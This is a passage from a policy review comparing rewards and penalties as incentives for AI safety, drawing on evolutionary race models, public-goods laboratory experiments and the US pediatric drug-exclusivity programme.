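If a penalty slows the punishing firm as much as the unsafe one, and is at least *s*, both firms stop and neither wins. This is bad for both, but it removes the unsafe firm's main advantage, which was easily beating safe rivals. A punishing firm still earns *B*/2*W* against another punishing firm, while an unsafe firm earns (1 − *p_r*)*sB*/2*W* against another unsafe firm. Punishing firms therefore do better whenever *p_r* is above 1 − 1/*s*. This is the lower edge of the dilemma zone, so a penalty strong enough to stop the unsafe firm works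 throughout the zone.

A weaker penalty *x* only delays the unsafe firm's victory. It then wins after *r* rounds, where *r* = (*W* − *x*)/(*s* − *x*), and punishing firms hold out against it if

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1}{s+2W/r}$$

This threshold falls as the delay gets longer. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a race of 100 rounds, a penalty that cuts the unsafe firm's speed by three-quarters lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.56.

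Now suppose that a reward adds *g* to the speed of a safe rival and costs the giver *k*. Two rewarding firms each move at 1 + *g* − *k*, but an unsafe firm still beats either of them. Rewarding firms hold out if

$$p_r > 1-\frac{1+g-k}{3s}$$

With a cost of 1.5 and a gain of 3, the threshold is about 0.44. That covers most of the dilemma zone, except the part between 0.33 and 0.44. A reward that gives the receiver no more speed than it takes from the giver doesn't lower the threshold, but an equally inefficient penalty does.

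Rewarding firms also compete with free-riders, which are safe firms that accept help but give none. With the same numbers, a free-rider advances four steps per round while the firm helping it goes backwards. Free-riders therefore replace rewarding firms, unsafe firms replace free-riders, rewarding firms replace unsafe firms, and the cycle repeats. Rewarding firms are rare at any given time, but they help safe behaviour return.

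In most of the dilemma zone, penalties reduced unsafe development at least as much as rewards did. Rewards did better only when they cost the giver a lot and helped the receiver much more. The reward just described met both conditions, and at a risk of 0.75 it left fewer unsafe firms than the equivalent penalty. When firms could use either kind of incentive, those that punished displaced those that rewarded, because punishing firms could accept rewards without giving any. The outcome was much the same as with penalties alone.

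### Over-regulation

Penalties did worse where the risk was low. At a disaster risk of 10 percent and the same speed advantage, two unsafe firms earn 67.5 each per round, while two safe firms earn 50 each. A penalty that hurts its target a lot and whoever imposes it only a little can still make safety spread, leaving every firm 17.5 worse off per round, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewards avoided this only because free-riders replaced the rewarding firms, and unsafe firms then replaced the free-riders.

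The paper therefore recommends rewards as the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and strong penalties when a high risk is clear from the start, as with new aircraft and medical products.

This advice treats over-regulation and under-regulation as comparable mistakes, which is doubtful for frontier AI. A disaster in the model destroys only the unsafe firm's own winnings. Suppose that it also harms outsiders by *h* times the value of the prize. Society then prefers safety when

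$$p_r > \frac{1-1/s}{1+h}$$

If the outside harm is nine times the prize, the risk threshold for a speed advantage of 1.5 falls from 33 percent to 3.3 percent. Requiring firms to be safe when the risk is 10 percent would then be sensible policy rather than over-regulation. Uncertainty about a risk of that size is a reason to prefer penalties, if the government can impose them.

Penalties that apply only to broken promises are another way to limit over-regulation. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), firms may promise each other to develop safely, and only those that break the promise face a sanction. Safety in the dilemma zone improved more than with punishment alone, and firms in low-risk races stayed free to move fast. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) makes the same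 comparison and adds that data on a new technology's risk are usually too scarce for simple sanctions or rewards to be enough. However, the scheme cannot punish a firm that never makes a promise, and if that firm's model endangers the public, the other firms' promises are of limited use.

### Rewards and fines from a government

A government can avoid the free-rider problem because it isn't in the race. At a risk of 60 percent, paying every safe firm just over 20 per round would make safety spread. Fining every unsafe firm the same amount would have the same effect, because imitation depends only on the difference between what safe and unsafe firms earn. Penalties therefore had an advantage in the race model largely because competitors imposed them.

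Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, combine the two instruments in a model of AI companies, their users and a regulator. A company can produce accurate information or cheaper false information. Accurate information spreads when

$$y(R_1+L_1)+zF(1+\alpha) > C_1$$

Here *y* is the share of users who rely on the company's output, *R*₁ is the revenue from accurate information, *L*₁ is the loss of reputation from false information and *C*₁ is the extra cost of accuracy. The regulator is active with probability *z*, pays a reward *F* for accuracy and imposes a penalty *αF* for false information.

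The reward and the penalty add together. If accuracy costs 10 and earns 4 from the market, and the regulator is active half the time, the two must total just over 12. A reward of that size would be enough without a fine, as would a reward of 4 with a fine slightly above 8. The authors conclude that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can curb misinformation, and that the combined pressures must pass a threshold.

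The model is less informative about whether rewards need to be backed by penalties. The penalty is a multiple of the reward, so removing the reward also removes the penalty, which makes it impossible to test fines alone. In the model, the regulator's costs are also the same whether it pays a reward or collects a fine, which leaves out the main financial difference between the two.

*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) models cooperation in general, not AI races. It measures an incentive by what everyone earns minus what the institution spends. Suppose 90 of 100 firms are safe and the incentive is $1 million per firm. Rewarding the safe firms costs the institution $90 million, but the firms receive all of it, so society loses nothing. Punishing the ten unsafe firms costs the institution only $10 million, but those firms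 also lose $10 million, so society is $20 million worse off.

A finance ministry would prefer the penalty, while an economist measuring total welfare might prefer the reward. But the comparison somewhat favors rewards, because it assumes that raising $90 million in taxes does no damage and that the money taken from punished firms disappears. If the penalty were a fine paid to the Treasury, society would lose only the $10 million spent on enforcement.

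A government could also switch between rewards and penalties. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) describes an institution that compares the cost of rewarding everyone who cooperates with the cost of punishing everyone who does not, and picks the cheaper option. If both work equally well per dollar, the institution switches from rewards to penalties once half cooperate, which matches Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest's rule of thumb. This gives some support to starting with rewards and adding penalties later, but the institution has to know exactly how many firms are cooperating.

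*Dynamic reward-penalty incentives and occupational health governance*, which models workplace health regulation, gives a different reason to adjust incentives over time. Under fixed rewards and penalties, firms repeatedly complied during inspections and relapsed afterwards. Compliance became stable when the regulator adjusted both as firms' behaviour changed. Penalties had more effect than rewards. The firms were simulated, so the result can't establish how real managers weigh a fine against a subsidy.

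### The same safety, but a different bill

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is clearer about who pays. It models one company that provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to run a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses business or pays a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can spend money on extra safety training.

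When the agencies do their own training, their preferred total level of safety is

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta\,b\,A}{\lambda}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

where *b* reflects how costly accidents are, *λ* is the price of a unit of safety training, *β* describes how quickly training reduces accidents, and *A* measures how much an agency's profits depend on its costs. A fine raises *b* and a subsidy lowers *λ*. Only the ratio of the two matters, so doubling the cost of accidents has the same effect on safety as halving the price of training. If *β* is 1, either policy raises safety by 41 percent.

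The two policies send the bill to different people. Consider an agency whose accidents cost $100 million divided by the number of units of training it buys, at $1 million per unit, and ignore the provider's own spending:

| Policy | Units of training | Agency's total cost, $ million | Effect on the public budget, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Fines that double the cost of accidents | 14.1 | 28.3 | +7.1 |
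| Subsidy for half the cost of training | 14.1 | 14.1 | −7.1 |

Tsoy warns that fines and strict audits reduce the profit from using AI, so they may slow its adoption or even drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money. The provider tends to spend too little on safety because its fees capture only some of the benefit that its training brings to every agency. The agencies would gain if they all contributed, but nobody organises this. Taxing the industry to fund part of the provider's subsidy might achieve the same result.

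The results apply only to fairly minor errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. An agency can compare the cost of training with the harm from a few embarrassing conversations, but it has no record of past accidents from which to estimate the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon.

### Subsidies that make a race more dangerous

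Tsoy's subsidy pays for safety training. A subsidy for computing power is riskier, because a developer can use the extra computing power to make its model either safer or more powerful. Jensen, with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, models developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In their model, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total performance, and a disaster hurts everyone.

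Cheap computing can reduce safety even when all developers are alike. In this model, multiplying a developer's spending on both safety and performance by *m* multiplies its odds of avoiding a disaster by

$$m^{\alpha-\theta\beta}$$

where *α* and *β* describe how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power, and *θ* describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and *θ* is 1.5, doubling both budgets lowers the odds of avoiding disaster by 16 percent. If *θ* is 0.5, it raises them by 19 percent. So a general subsidy for computing helps only if safety research can keep up with the more powerful models that it makes possible.

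In Jensen's results, subsidizing only the more careful developer can backfire if it is only somewhat more cautious than its rival. The rival may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer's extra spending on safety may not be enough to compensate. The subsidy is more likely to reduce risk when the rival thinks safety takes almost no effort, because such a rival is otherwise likely to win, and preventing that does a good deal for safety. This result requires that only the winner can cause a disaster.

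Which developer to subsidise also depends on what "cautious" means. In these results, a cautious developer believes safety is hard to achieve. When the researchers instead defined caution as expecting a disaster to be more costly, subsidising the less cautious developer was often better. With a comfortable lead, that developer feels less pressure to cut corners, and the more cautious one is reluctant to cut them in response. A government would find this policy very hard to defend, and would need to be sure it had understood both companies correctly.

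A huge subsidy to one developer always works in the model, because once rivals can no longer compete, that developer can make a disaster extremely unlikely without losing the race. This amounts to creating a monopoly and trusting it. The result may not hold if the developer wants more powerful AI for its own sake, not just to win.

The researchers could not solve the model with algebra, so they used a computer to check their claims under many combinations of assumptions. The direction of the effects is more useful than the exact thresholds. Jensen's own summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety and that a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

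### Payments that can be withdrawn

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a system in which AI companies must hire private regulators to check that they meet government targets. A thorough regulator catches 60 percent of unsafe companies in the main example, and a lax one catches none. Being thorough costs the regulator 1 unit per company. Companies can see which kind of regulator they have, and many will behave safely only if it is thorough.

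The government could pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it could pay them routinely and take the money back if they miss one. With a payment of 1.2 and companies that adjust to their regulator, the regulator earns:

| Payment | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Routine payment, withdrawn after a miss | 0.2 | 0 |

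The bounty fails because a thorough regulator deters companies from being unsafe and so collects no bounties. The regulator eventually stops being thorough, and the companies notice and become unsafe again. A withdrawable payment rewards the regulator for keeping companies safe, which gives it a reason to stay thorough. Bova and colleagues show that the payment must exceed the extra cost of thoroughness divided by 1 − *q*², where *q* is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe company.

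Some regulators in the model still become lax, because they have little reason to keep checking once companies are used to behaving safely. Overpaying regulators is also a risk, since it keeps them thorough even when the danger is low and society would be better off letting companies move fast. A government regulator with the same detection rate eliminates unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone but causes far more over-regulation outside it.

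How much this matters again depends on who suffers from a disaster. Bova and colleagues give the illustrative case of language models with a disaster risk of around 50 percent and a speed advantage of around 4. The dilemma zone then starts at a disaster risk of 75 percent, so regulation mostly counts as excessive in their model even though half of the unsafe projects end in disaster. Regulation looked much better when they added harm to outsiders worth 20 percent of society's benefit from getting AI sooner. When the harm to outsiders was large enough, over-regulation was no longer an important concern.

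In this model, the regulator receives the reward that can be withdrawn. The AI company gets no reward, must by law hire a regulator, and must slow down if caught being unsafe. The government can withdraw a regulator's payment only if it discovers for itself an unsafe company that the regulator missed. Journalists might help with this. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes commentators who can investigate either developers or regulators.

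A government could apply the same idea to developers directly. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a paper mainly about energy use, suggests that an AI company might pay a deposit and get it back with interest if its model causes no safety issues for a set period. On a $100 million deposit at 5 percent interest, the reward is at most $5 million and the potential loss is $100 million, so nearly all of the incentive comes from the penalty. If the deposit were optional, the participation condition would apply and a developer that expected safety issues would not pay it, but requiring the deposit would make the scheme a mandate.

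### Why the models disagree

In Han and colleagues' race, a disaster ruins only the firm that took the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that both lose all their future profits if either pushes AI too far beyond what safety research can handle. Each can choose any speed from a complete pause to a flat-out race. When the danger is moderate, both firms race if each expects the other to race, but they can both hold back without outside rewards or penalties if each expects the other to do so.

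If this is closer to the truth, an incentive might work mainly by changing what developers expect of one another. A modest reward or a believable threat could then achieve a lot, provided each developer can see what the others are doing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of recent race models, reports that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden.

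The dilemma zone in Han and colleagues' model also depends on how the prize is divided. If the second firm to finish still gets a quarter of the prize, then with a speed advantage of 1.5 the top of the zone falls from 0.78 to 0.60, because a safe firm no longer loses everything by finishing late. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that advanced AI may support several coexisting products, and that shared safety tests or agreements to share extraordinary profits could make development less like a race. Profit-sharing would be an unusual incentive for safety because it works by making winning less valuable.

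Smaller technical choices can also change a result. In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, a weak safety rule can lower total investment in safety. Tsoy finds no such effect from minimum standards, and attributes the difference to the other model's simpler treatment of safety costs and its lack of competition and bargaining among the companies. Which result is the better guide to policy depends on which model describes the industry more accurately.

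Researchers must choose values for the speed advantage and the risk of disaster because models of this kind can't measure either, and the policy advice changes with those values. Nobody knows whether skipping safety work makes a frontier developer 5 percent faster or three times as fast, and the answer probably depends on which work is skipped. The models also assume that someone can tell safe from unsafe development at least some of the time, and the available tests may not be good enough for that.

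Another weakness is how firms learn in these models, where a population of 100 firms can try strategies, suffer disasters and copy the survivors. In reality there are only a few frontier developers, and they may run the decisive race only once. If the first serious accident is a global catastrophe, no firm will be able to learn from it. Real developers also plan ahead, hire lobbyists and argue with regulators about what counts as safe. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that falling behind may also change their behaviour.

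## Laboratory experiments on reward and punishment

In the race models, simulated firms copy whichever strategy earns more. Real people are less predictable, and researchers have studied for decades how they respond to rewards and punishments in games played for small sums of money. The players are mostly students, but researchers can give some groups a reward, others a penalty and others both while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible in real industries.

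### The public goods game

Most of this research uses a game in which players pay for something they all share. In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods* (Sefton, Shupp and Walker, 2007), four players each receive six tokens per round. Each token a player keeps earns them 10 cents, while each token they put in the group account earns 5 cents for every player, including the contributor.

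| Choices in the group | Each contributor earns | Each non-contributor earns |
|---|---:|---:|
| All four contribute everything | $1.20 | – |
| Three contribute everything, one keeps everything | $0.90 | $1.50 |
| All four keep everything | – | $0.60 |

Contributing a token costs a player 10 cents and returns only 5, but it gives the other three players 15 cents between them. A player who keeps all six tokens is therefore 30 cents better off than one who contributes them, whatever the others do. But if all four players keep their tokens, they earn half of what they would have earned by contributing them all.

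In general, if each dollar contributed pays *α* dollars to each of *n* members, the conflict arises when

$$\alpha < 1 < \alpha n$$

Here *α* is 0.5 and *n* is 4. Purely selfish players would contribute nothing, but real players usually contribute something. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) describes one test in which about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that they would earn more by keeping the money, and the rest came from confusion. Contributions tend to fall as the game is repeated, though. Sefton's players contributed 53 percent of their tokens in the first round and 44 percent in the tenth.

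Safety work is similar in that the developer pays for it and much of the benefit goes to others. Rewards and penalties can both remove the temptation to free-ride. In Sefton's game, either a 30-cent penalty for keeping everything or a 30-cent reward for contributing everything would be enough.

### Three experiments that disagree

Sefton, Shupp and Walker divided 144 students into 36 groups. After ten ordinary rounds, nine groups continued as before. In the other 27, players saw what the others had contributed each round, then each received six more tokens to keep or spend on other players. In nine of these groups, players could spend a token to take 10 cents from another player. In another nine they could spend it to give another player 10 cents, and in the last nine they could do either.

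Rewards raised contributions for a while, but contributions began to fall sharply in round 17 and ended below those in the ordinary game. Players spent 41 percent of their extra tokens on rewards in the first round that allowed them and 3 percent in the last. With punishment, contributions stayed above half, even though spending on punishment fell from 31 to 16 percent of the extra tokens. Groups that could use both rewards and punishment contributed and earned the most.

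Each condition had only nine groups, so the differences are less certain than this description suggests. Over the ten rounds, only combining rewards and punishment raised contributions significantly at the 5 percent level (p = 0.016). The p-values were 0.089 for rewards alone and 0.19 for punishment alone.

Rewards seem to have worked quite well on the players who received them, but they faded because other players stopped giving them. Sefton and colleagues estimated that a player who received one token in reward contributed about one more token in the next round, whereas a punishment of one token raised contributions by only about a tenth of a token. A tax credit does not depend on anyone's continuing generosity. Once Congress has passed it, the Treasury has to pay until the law changes, so this failure is less of a worry for a government scheme.

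*The Carrot or the Stick* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2003) used a simpler two-person game. A proposer divides $2.40 with a responder and must offer at least 40 cents. Depending on the version, the responder can then reward the proposer, punish the proposer, do either, or do neither. Each cent the responder spends raises or lowers the proposer's earnings by 5 cents. Players made ten decisions, each with a different partner.

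Rewards could have made both sides better off. A proposer who offers $1.20 instead of 40 cents gives up 80 cents. The responder can restore all of it by spending 16 cents, and is still 64 cents ahead. But a selfish responder has no reason to reward the proposer once the offer is made, and a proposer who expects this will offer the minimum. In the experiment, rewards alone had little influence on how much proposers offered, punishment alone had some, and the two together had an effect that Andreoni and colleagues call "dramatic".

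The best result for rewards came from Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009), in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation*. They had 192 people play a public goods game for 50 rounds in fixed groups of four, without telling them when it would end. Players could recognise each other from one round to the next. Sixteen groups played the ordinary game, ten could also punish, eleven could also reward, and eleven could do both.

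Contributions fell in the ordinary game and stayed high in the other three. Rewards sustained contributions as well as punishment did, and players used rewards more as time went on. Groups that could reward also earned more money. When both tools were available, groups more inclined to reward good contributors contributed more, while an inclination to punish poor ones made no measurable difference. This last comparison is weaker evidence than the rest because the researchers did not decide which groups would reward more, and the groups that did may have contained more cooperative people.

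The higher earnings also came largely from the game's rules. A reward was worth more to the person who received it than it cost the giver, so a group could make money by exchanging rewards without anyone contributing. Rand and colleagues acknowledge that the higher totals follow from this. As a share of the maximum that each set of rules allowed, earnings did not differ significantly between reward and punishment. A cash subsidy is more like a reward in Sefton's game, which moved 10 cents from one person to another. Some of Arbel's proposed benefits, such as access to government data, may be closer to the rewards in Rand's game, since they could be worth far more to a developer than they cost the government.

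### What explains the disagreement

| | Andreoni and colleagues | Sefton and colleagues | Rand and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can players recognise one another later? | No, a new partner each time | No, same group but identities hidden | Yes |
| When does it end? | After one exchange | After a known final round | Players do not know |
| What does a reward cost? | 1 cent for 5 | 10 cents for 10 | Less than it is worth |
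| Reward alone | Little effect | Early rise, then collapse | As good as punishment |
| Both together | Much better than either | Highest contributions | No better than reward alone |

Whether players interact repeatedly under lasting identities probably explains most of the difference in how well rewards worked. A player who can recognise others has a selfish reason to reward them, since they may return the favour. Making rewards cheap is evidently not enough, because Andreoni's responders could give 5 cents at a cost of 1 cent and rewards still did little. But nobody changed these features one at a time across the three experiments, and Andreoni's also used a different game, so this explanation is an inference.

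Frontier developers know each other's identities and will deal with each other and with governments for years, so their situation is closer to Rand's setting. But a race towards a decisive technology would have something like a final round, and a developer that expected to win soon would care much less about next year's rewards.

The same features may explain why combining the tools helped in two experiments and not in the third. Punishment had room to help where rewards alone failed, but it had little to add in Rand's groups, which were already cooperating well with rewards. In *Mixing the Carrots with the Sticks*, Mitchell and Nikiforakis found that participants treated rewards and punishment as substitutes when enforcing a norm, spending less on each when they could also use the other. A combination can still work better than either tool alone, but a government that introduces rewards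 might become less willing to use its penalties.

### The pooled evidence

Single experiments with nine or eleven groups per condition can easily mislead. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) combined 187 results from 76 papers. The effect size, *d*, is the difference in average cooperation between people with and without the incentive, divided by the standard deviation. The average effect was 0.70 for punishment and 0.51 for rewards. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the typical person facing punishment cooperates more than about 76 percent of people without any incentive. For rewards, the figure is about 69 percent.

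The difference between rewards and punishments was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for supporters of rewards, but only 33 of the 187 results concerned rewards, and the average effect of rewards could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.70. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the estimates imply that the true effect of either tool in a new setting could be slightly negative or very large.

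They also found that incentives that cost something to give worked better than free ones, perhaps because paying for them shows that the giver is sincere. If so, a medal that costs nothing might do less than its promoters hope. They found no clear difference between incentives from other players and incentives from a central source, such as the experimenter. This makes the results easier to apply to governments, since the players in the three experiments above rewarded and punished one another.

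Punishment worked better when people stayed in the same group than when they met strangers, so repetition helps penalties as well as rewards. Balliet and colleagues left out conditions that combined rewards and punishments, so their analysis cannot show whether the two work better together. They also measured only whether people cooperated more, not whether the gain was worth the cost of monitoring and incentives.

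The effect of punishment depended heavily on where people played. One set of studies in the analysis, by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, covered 16 samples. The effect was 1.36 in the United States and 2.14 in Australia, but about zero in Greece, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rand and colleagues point out that people in Greece and Oman who contributed little often punished those who contributed a lot. Penalties evidently need to fall on the right people. A regulator that fined careful developers because of bad tests or political grudges could expect similarly poor results.

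### Choosing a group with penalties

In these experiments, the researchers decided who would face penalties. In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let players choose whether to face them, which brings their experiment closer to the problem of developers who refuse to take part. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group with no such powers, then decided how much to contribute to their own group's account.

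Most players avoided the group with sanctions at first. They then moved into it, contributed heavily, and left the other group empty.

In a later repeat of the experiment, each player had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them equally. Each member of a group therefore gets 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and 20 if nobody contributes. A free-rider does well only while there are contributors to exploit, so once the contributors have moved to the group with sanctions, even a selfish person has a reason to follow them and contribute.

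The original experiment had only 84 participants in one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it exactly with 1,008 participants in seven European laboratories. The results in five laboratories met all the criteria for success that the researchers had set in advance. The results in the other two were weaker but still favoured the group with sanctions. This is reassuring for a finding in social science, although Lo Iacono and colleagues claim only that it holds in Europe.

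The experiment gives some support to voluntary schemes that include penalties. Developers might accept inspections and fines if joining let them trust their rivals, and the first few to join could attract the rest. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rewards from that of penalties, because the successful group allowed both.

A larger difficulty in applying the experiment to AI is that a developer that refuses to join a safety scheme still benefits from its rivals' caution, and may gain customers while they are testing. In the experiment, contributions benefited only members of the same group, so players who stayed outside got nothing from those who had joined. An AI safety scheme would therefore have to give its members something valuable that outsiders cannot get, such as government contracts or shared information about attacks.

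### When money weakens willingness

Some people behave well because they think they should, and an incentive can interfere with that. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published the best-known examples in 2000. They gave 160 Israeli students a 50-question test. Students with no payment per answer got about 28 right. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer got about 23, while those who earned one or three shekels got about 34. In a second experiment, pairs of school pupils collected about 239 shekels for charity without pay, 154 when the researchers paid them 1 percent of what they raised, and 219 when the researchers paid them 10 percent.

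Small fines can have the same problem. Gneezy and Rustichini also studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents ten shekels for collecting their children more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents may have begun to see the extra time as a service they could buy, or learned that nothing worse than the fine would happen to them.

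Balliet and colleagues include two experiments by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick in which a penalty reduced cooperation, with effects of −0.43 and −0.67. They suggest that penalties can turn an ethical decision into a business decision, but that this shift need not matter if the penalty is strong and hard to escape. The participants earned no money from their choices, so acting on principle may have been easier for them than it would be for a company.

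Incentives can also weaken the pressure people put on one another. Fuster and Meier, in *Another Hidden Cost of Incentives*, added a payment for contributing to a public goods game in which players could already punish free-riders. Players then punished free-riders less harshly, and average contributions were no higher than without the payment. A tax credit for safety could have a similar effect. If employees and rival companies began to see safety work as something the government pays for, they might be less angry with a developer that chose not to do it.

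Penalties can also crowd out goodwill. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied a game in which one player pays another a wage and hopes for cooperation in return. When the first player could punish the second, wages fell, and so did the cooperation people offer in return for trust. Strong punishment that the first player had committed to in advance worked best, while players often set weak punishments badly.

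These effects are common but do not always occur. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and found that incentives often weakened people's willingness to help and less often strengthened it. The positive averages in the 2011 analysis suggest that the direct effect of an incentive usually outweighs any loss of goodwill. In practice, incentives should not be token amounts. A $1 million fine for skipping a $10 million safety test could do more harm than no fine if a developer that had felt obliged to run the test came to see the fine as a cheaper option.

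### From students to developers

The stakes in these games are small. Sefton's students earned an average of $28.91 for about an hour, and a free-rider gained at most 30 cents a round. A player can give up 30 cents to be fair or to avoid disapproval. A developer deciding whether to delay a model may have billions of dollars at stake, and its managers answer to investors. This suggests that companies will behave more like the selfish players of economic theory. If so, crowding out is less of a danger, but small rewards and honours will also achieve less than they do with students. But many researchers at AI companies care about safety for its own sake, and they may respond more like the people in the experiments.

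Players in these games could also see exactly how much everyone had contributed, but outsiders cannot easily check a developer's safety work. If Sefton's players had been able to contribute two tokens and claim they had contributed six, rewards and punishments would often have gone to the wrong people.

The experiments also measure average contributions, and each token a player withholds does the same small amount of damage. A single AI developer could cause a catastrophe, so rewards and penalties could raise average cooperation equally and still differ in how well they prevent catastrophes.

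Averages also hide large differences between groups. Some of Sefton's groups sustained high contributions under every set of rules, including the ordinary game. But in the punishment-only condition, two of the nine groups punished much more than the others, and their eight members were among the nine lowest earners. A researcher can conclude from the average of nine groups that punishment worked fairly well, but a government has only one frontier AI industry and cannot tell in advance which kind of group it will resemble.

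## Other industries that used rewards, requirements or both

Governments have paid drug companies, hospitals and power companies, regulated them, and often done both at once, with billions of dollars at stake rather than the few dollars a student has in a laboratory game. Drug trials in children offer the closest thing to a direct comparison, because the United States has applied both a reward and a requirement to the same companies, under the same regulator, since 2003.

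### Paying for drug trials in children

Doctors often have to give children drugs that companies have tested only on adults. *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) reports that, historically, only a quarter of the drugs on the US market had enough data to support instructions for children. The problem resembles the one in AI safety because the company pays for a trial that may produce unwelcome results, while much of the benefit goes to patients who would have received the drug anyway.

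In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked companies for more pediatric data, but very few new studies followed. Congress added a reward in 1997. A company that completes the studies the FDA requests in writing gets six extra months of market exclusivity, which delays competition from generics. The agency also issued a rule in December 1998 requiring studies, but a federal court struck it down in October 2002 because the agency had exceeded its authority, as Karst (2026) recounts in *The Dark Side of PREA*. Congress gave the agency that authority in December 2003 with the Pediatric Research Equity Act (PREA).

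By 2007, the reward programme had generated more than 300 studies and led to new labels for more than 115 products. This is decent evidence that a reward achieves more than a request, but weaker evidence that it works without a requirement, because the 1998 rule was in place for nearly four of those ten years and the new Act for the last three. Some companies may have run trials they expected to be required to run anyway.

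Li and colleagues estimated what the reward was worth to the makers of nine drugs that the companies had submitted between 2002 and 2004. Their calculation comes down to

$$\text{net return}=\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,(1-t)\,S}{(1+r)^{y}}-C$$

where *S* is yearly sales after discounts, *m* is the share of sales left after production and marketing costs (50 percent), *t* is the tax rate (30 percent), *r* is the discount rate (8 percent), *y* is the number of years until the exclusivity ends, and *C* is the after-tax cost of the trials. The half is there because the reward lasts half a year. Five of the nine drugs show how widely the result varied:

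| Condition treated | Yearly sales, $ million | Cost of trials, $ million | Net return from six months, $ million | Net return from three months, $ million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Acid reflux | 3,811 | 6.9 | 507.9 | 250.5 |
| Depression and anxiety | 2,147 | 34.7 | 242.4 | 103.8 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 1,453 | 6.2 | 134.3 | 64.0 |
| High blood pressure | 302 | 10.4 | 40.9 | 15.3 |
| Bacterial infection | 28 | 13.2 | −8.9 | −11.1 |

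The reward depends on how well the drug sells to adults, not on how much children need the research. The maker of the reflux drug earned back its costs more than 70 times over. The maker of the antibiotic lost money, though its trials led to approval for children as young as three months, which the company may have wanted apart from the reward.

These nine drugs make the programme look more lucrative than it usually was. Five of them had sales above $1 billion a year, compared with 13 of the 59 drugs submitted in the period. The median drug of the 59 had sales of about $181 million a year. With typical trial costs, its maker's net return under the formula would be roughly $12 million to $18 million, depending on how long the maker had to wait for the extra six months. Li and colleagues also left out some costs, such as developing a liquid version for small children.

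Congress was then considering halving the reward to three months. As the table shows, the cut would still have left the reflux drug's maker with a quarter of a billion dollars, but it would have made antibiotics and blood pressure drugs even less attractive to study.

### What the reward missed and what it cost

Companies rarely refuse the offer. FDA's report to Congress, *Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act and Pediatric Research Equity Act*, shows that companies accepted 92 of 96 written requests between July 2015 and June 2020. But the agency suggests that it tends to request studies companies are willing to do. Companies often propose the studies themselves, and between July 2017 and June 2020 they submitted 170 proposals while the agency issued 48 requests. Many lost interest after the agency told them that a proposal was inadequate. The 96 percent acceptance rate is therefore weak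 evidence of how companies would respond to a less welcome request.

The four that declined did so for reasons an AI regulator would recognize. They disagreed about the study design, objected to doing more than the law already required, doubted the studies were feasible, or had too little exclusivity left to finish in time.

The programme also offers nothing to the maker of a drug whose exclusivity has already expired. Since 2002, the government has paid for trials of such drugs through the National Institutes of Health. These trials led to new labels for three drugs by 2016 and seven more in the following five years. The FDA reports that neither the reward nor the requirement has done much for research on diseases specific to newborns. A reward tied to sales attracts research on profitable drugs, so other research needs a different source of funding.

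Pediatric exclusivity needs no line in the federal budget, but patients, insurers and public health programmes pay brand-name prices for another six months. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports on an analysis of 54 drugs that earned the reward between 2007 and 2012. Their makers spent $4.9 billion on 141 trials with 20,240 children. The median net return was $176 million, and the median ratio of net return to investment was 680 percent. The researchers thought direct federal funding might be cheaper for consumers and at least as good for public health.

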